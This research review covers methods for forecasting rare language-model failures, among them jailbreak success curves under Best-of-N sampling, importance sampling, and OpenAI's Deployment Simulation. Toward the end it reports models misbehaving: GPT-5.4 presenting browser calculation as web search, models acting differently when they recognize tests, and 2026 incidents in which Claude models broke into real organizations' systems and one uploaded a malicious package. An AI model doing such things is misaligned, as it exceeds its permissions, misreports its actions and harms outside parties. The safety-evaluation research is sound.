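Jones and colleagues checked this on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling actual responses. They drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The highest probabilities often followed a straight line again, though with some noise. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming the worst test query would remain the worst. The error in plain probability is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. When the worst query passed 50% only in the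 deployment set, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

The check is encouraging, but it only covers fairly common failures. A hundred responses are too few to reliably detect a probability much below 1%, and measuring a probability of one in a million would take a great deal of compute. A response can also contain a key word without being correct or useful.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration afterward. If x₁ to xₖ are the sampled responses, the estimate is:

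(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the response under the original model, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the altered model. Suppose the altered model gives harmful responses 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely under the original. A hundred samples from the altered model will contain about ten harmful responses, each counting as one-thousandth, so the estimate is 0.01/100, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 responses to find one harmful response.

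The ratio p/q varies between responses, and the estimate becomes unreliable if a few responses have very large ratios. The altered model must therefore stay close to the original. It must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues searched for the alteration that best met both requirements. On five small open models, they matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

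The researchers could check these estimates only where direct sampling works. Their reference values came from 10,000 responses per query. At a probability of one in 10,000, that sample would include about one harmful answer, so the accuracy of much smaller estimates remains untested. The method also relies on another model to judge which responses are harmful. It requires access to the weights, the numbers that define the model, because it alters the model's internal activations. Outside testers of commercial models usually lack that access.

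Newer methods try to avoid some of these difficulties. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that building a suitable altered model can require examples of the rare behavior. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling to partly written responses that look likely to end in the behavior. Pernice and Aranguri measure failures in blends of a model and a less safe version, then extrapolate to the original. On one small model, their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify the prompts that could produce failures. It also outperformed importance sampling, though their version of importance sampling used a fixed unsafe model, without the search that Angell and colleagues carried out.

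More efficient estimates also let researchers measure how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals and to 61% of their most dangerous rewordings. A measurement for one wording is thus a poor guide to the request as a whole, so a test set for Jones and colleagues' method needs to cover the different ways people ask for the same thing.

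Angell and colleagues used 30% of these rewordings as a test set to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, the deployment set, and the predictions were close. But the deployment set was only about twice as large as the test set, and they used the measured distribution without extending its tail. They also split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets. The result therefore does not show how accurate the estimates would be for new requests.

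## Do the forecasts hold? Later theory, new estimates and deployment data

Hughes and colleagues found their power law by fitting a curve to data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a simple calculation seems to contradict it. If a request succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. When they reanalyzed the jailbreaking data, they found that each request followed the exponential pattern and that the power law appeared only in the average over all 159 requests. They found the same for models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

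Six of the paper's ten authors also worked on the original study, so it is not an independent check. But this overlap does not affect the validity of its main result, which is a mathematical proof.

### Why the average slows down

Suppose a test set contains three requests, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per attempt.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average success |
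|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The easiest request soon almost always succeeds at least once, and the average chance that every attempt fails then depends on the harder requests. After 1,000 attempts, only the hardest request still affects that average, which falls from 12% to 0.0015% by 10,000 attempts. The average success rate would keep rising slowly only if the set included even harder requests.

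Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how many such requests it takes. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of requests, meaning how many have success probabilities around a given p, is close to C × p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large N:

−log(ASR) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, which here contributes only a constant. The formula has the same form as Hughes and colleagues' curve, with the same exponent b. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, if the average follows a power law, the density must have this shape near zero.

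After N attempts, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and most with p well below 1/N have not. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N, which for this density is proportional to N^(−b). The exponent thus depends on which requests the testers chose as well as on the model.

This also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than any power law. In the data that Schaeffer and colleagues used, every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so none was hard enough to slow the rise in the average success rate.

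### Predicting the curve from 100 attempts

If the curve depends on the distribution of success probabilities, a tester can estimate that distribution and calculate the curve from it. The tester can also use the number of requests that never succeeded to estimate how much of the distribution lies below the lowest rate the test can detect. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent this way with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting. The two methods' estimates agreed less closely on the real jailbreaking data than on the mathematics data.

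Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α plays the role of b. After measuring the success rate at n attempts and estimating α, they predict the rate at a larger number N:

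ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 75% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 90%. A larger α means faster growth. The paper mistakenly reverses this relationship in one passage, but the formula is clear.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of attack, model and grader on the same 159 requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The paper's introduction gives the average error as 1.25, but the individual results average to 1.66.

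The baseline was weak, since it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. The average also includes several easy cases in which nearly every request had succeeded by 1,000 attempts. For the random text changes that Hughes and colleagues used, the average error was 2.8 points, much lower than the baseline's 19, and the worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests, and that the forecasts may change if the requests do.

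They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

Comparisons between models can also change with the number of responses sampled. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, unaltered, to several small models. When the models always picked the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

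### Does the power law continue?

Biroli argues that there is no true power law because the success probabilities are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with probabilities extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises as N grows. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

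For two of the models, Biroli fitted three kinds of curve to results for up to 100 attempts and extended them to 10,000. The log-normal curve predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta curve was off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and the fixed power law by 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the grader. On the smaller model, the Beta curve was as accurate as the log-normal up to about 300 attempts, and became less accurate only once the average chance of still failing was below 0.1%.

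Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes the change to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the average follows that request's exponential curve, as in the last row of the table above. Smaller subsets of Biroli's 400 requests reached this point after fewer attempts, which supports the explanation.

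The evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most experiments added random noise to a model's internal representation of a request instead of changing the text, though a check with altered text gave a similar pattern. Nobody has shown that the exponent drifts in the same way for large commercial models.

The dispute matters mainly for long extrapolations. The earlier two-point estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 78% at 10,000 attempts and an exponent of 0.28. If the exponent stays there, the rate at 100,000 attempts will be 88%. If it averages 0.5 beyond 10,000 attempts, the rate will be 92%. But the number of attempts needed to reach 95% drops from about 3 million to about 230,000. In that case, a developer who relied on the fixed exponent would overestimate the attempts needed by a factor of more than ten.

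The forecasts can also be too high, because the Beta and log-normal models both assume that every request will eventually succeed. If a safeguard makes some requests impossible, the curve will level off below 100%. A test with 10,000 attempts cannot distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in a billion.

### Opposite ends of the distribution

None of this supports or undermines the forecasts that Jones and colleagues made for new queries. Although the two power laws look alike, the attack success rate at large N depends on the requests that are hardest to break, with probabilities near zero, while the worst-query risk depends on the most dangerous queries, with the highest probabilities.

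Suppose that the worst of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1%. Adding one query that elicits the behavior half the time raises the worst-query risk from 1% to 50%, but it can change the share of queries that eventually elicit the behavior by only about 0.01 percentage points. Making the thousand hardest queries a hundred times less likely to elicit the behavior could noticeably lower the attack success rate at 10,000 attempts while leaving the worst-query risk unchanged. Claims about the highest elicitation probabilities therefore need separate evidence.

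In an outside test, the Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

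Jones and colleagues' own forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, but those forecasts used queries written by a model. This comparison shows that a method can work on one source of queries and consistently underestimate the risk on another. The result may not extend to forecasts of dangerous behavior in Claude, because these models are small and offensive first words are a minor harm.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model so that its worst cases would lie closer to the forecast line. On toxic messages, this cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. However, a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In a separate experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. Training it without a safeguard against worse behavior made the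 forecasts more accurate but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

### Checking predictions against real use

All the tests described so far compare one experiment with another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predictions with what the company's models did after release, using a method called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take past conversations with an older model, remove its last response and have the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then measures how often the new responses show each kind of misbehavior. After release, the researchers use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

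The study covered 20 kinds of misbehavior and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with users' identifying details removed. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 responses, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Some errors were much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the observed rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers attribute this error mostly to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They suspect that the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software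 setup that generated the simulated responses and the one that served real users. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The method was also no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. It helped more when the rate changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a warning, and came closer in 8 of those 11 cases. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They made their predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

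If the grader overlooks some kind of deception, that deception will be missing from both the predicted and the observed rate, so a good match between the two does not show that the grader detected every kind.

The main strength of Deployment Simulation is its realistic queries. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and close to 100% of conventional tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which would make any forecast of bad behavior based on that test too low.

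The main weakness of Deployment Simulation is that, according to OpenAI, it cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Jones and colleagues extrapolate, so they can forecast failures at up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they test. But they used artificial queries and had to choose a behavior in advance. They also forecast how likely the worst query is to produce the behavior, whereas Deployment Simulation estimates the average rate over all messages.

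A developer could combine the two by drawing test queries from past conversations, measuring each one's elicitation probability and extrapolating the trend. The WildChat experiment comes close to this, and its forecasts were too low. Williams and colleagues suggest extending the method differently, by oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for responses.

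*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method for estimating the probability of rarer behaviors without realistic queries. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. With 3,700 queries, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens for about 1 in 3,000 prompts. The prompts were random strings of tokens generated with the help of a small model, and using a different small model sometimes changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers warn that their figures can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

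### Use in safety reports

No published system card (a developer's description of a model's safety tests) or risk report appears to apply Best-of-N scaling curves or the Gumbel-tail method. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. According to their summary, which mentions neither method, they relied mainly on Claude Opus 4's capabilities, behavior and safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, says Deployment Simulation has already informed its decisions about releasing models.

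Incidents in 2026 suggest what forecasts could add to pre-release auditing. During cybersecurity exercises, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic wrote afterward that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

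The behavior looks extremely rare across all of Anthropic's testing. The four incidents involved seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and related work found no others as severe. A random sample of one million of those transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven runs.

But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If that rate is right, two runs of the exercise would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Before release, Anthropic had never run an exercise like this one, which gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

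More samples from the existing tests, or a forecast based on them, would probably not have closed this gap, because the tests did not include the kind of situation that caused the failure. Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models, but forecasting this failure would still have required someone to think of testing faulty exercises. With a few dozen such exercises, and a measured probability of harmful action for each, the Gumbel-tail method could have estimated how likely harmful action would be in the worst of several thousand more. Anthropic has since added one faulty exercise to its pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain.
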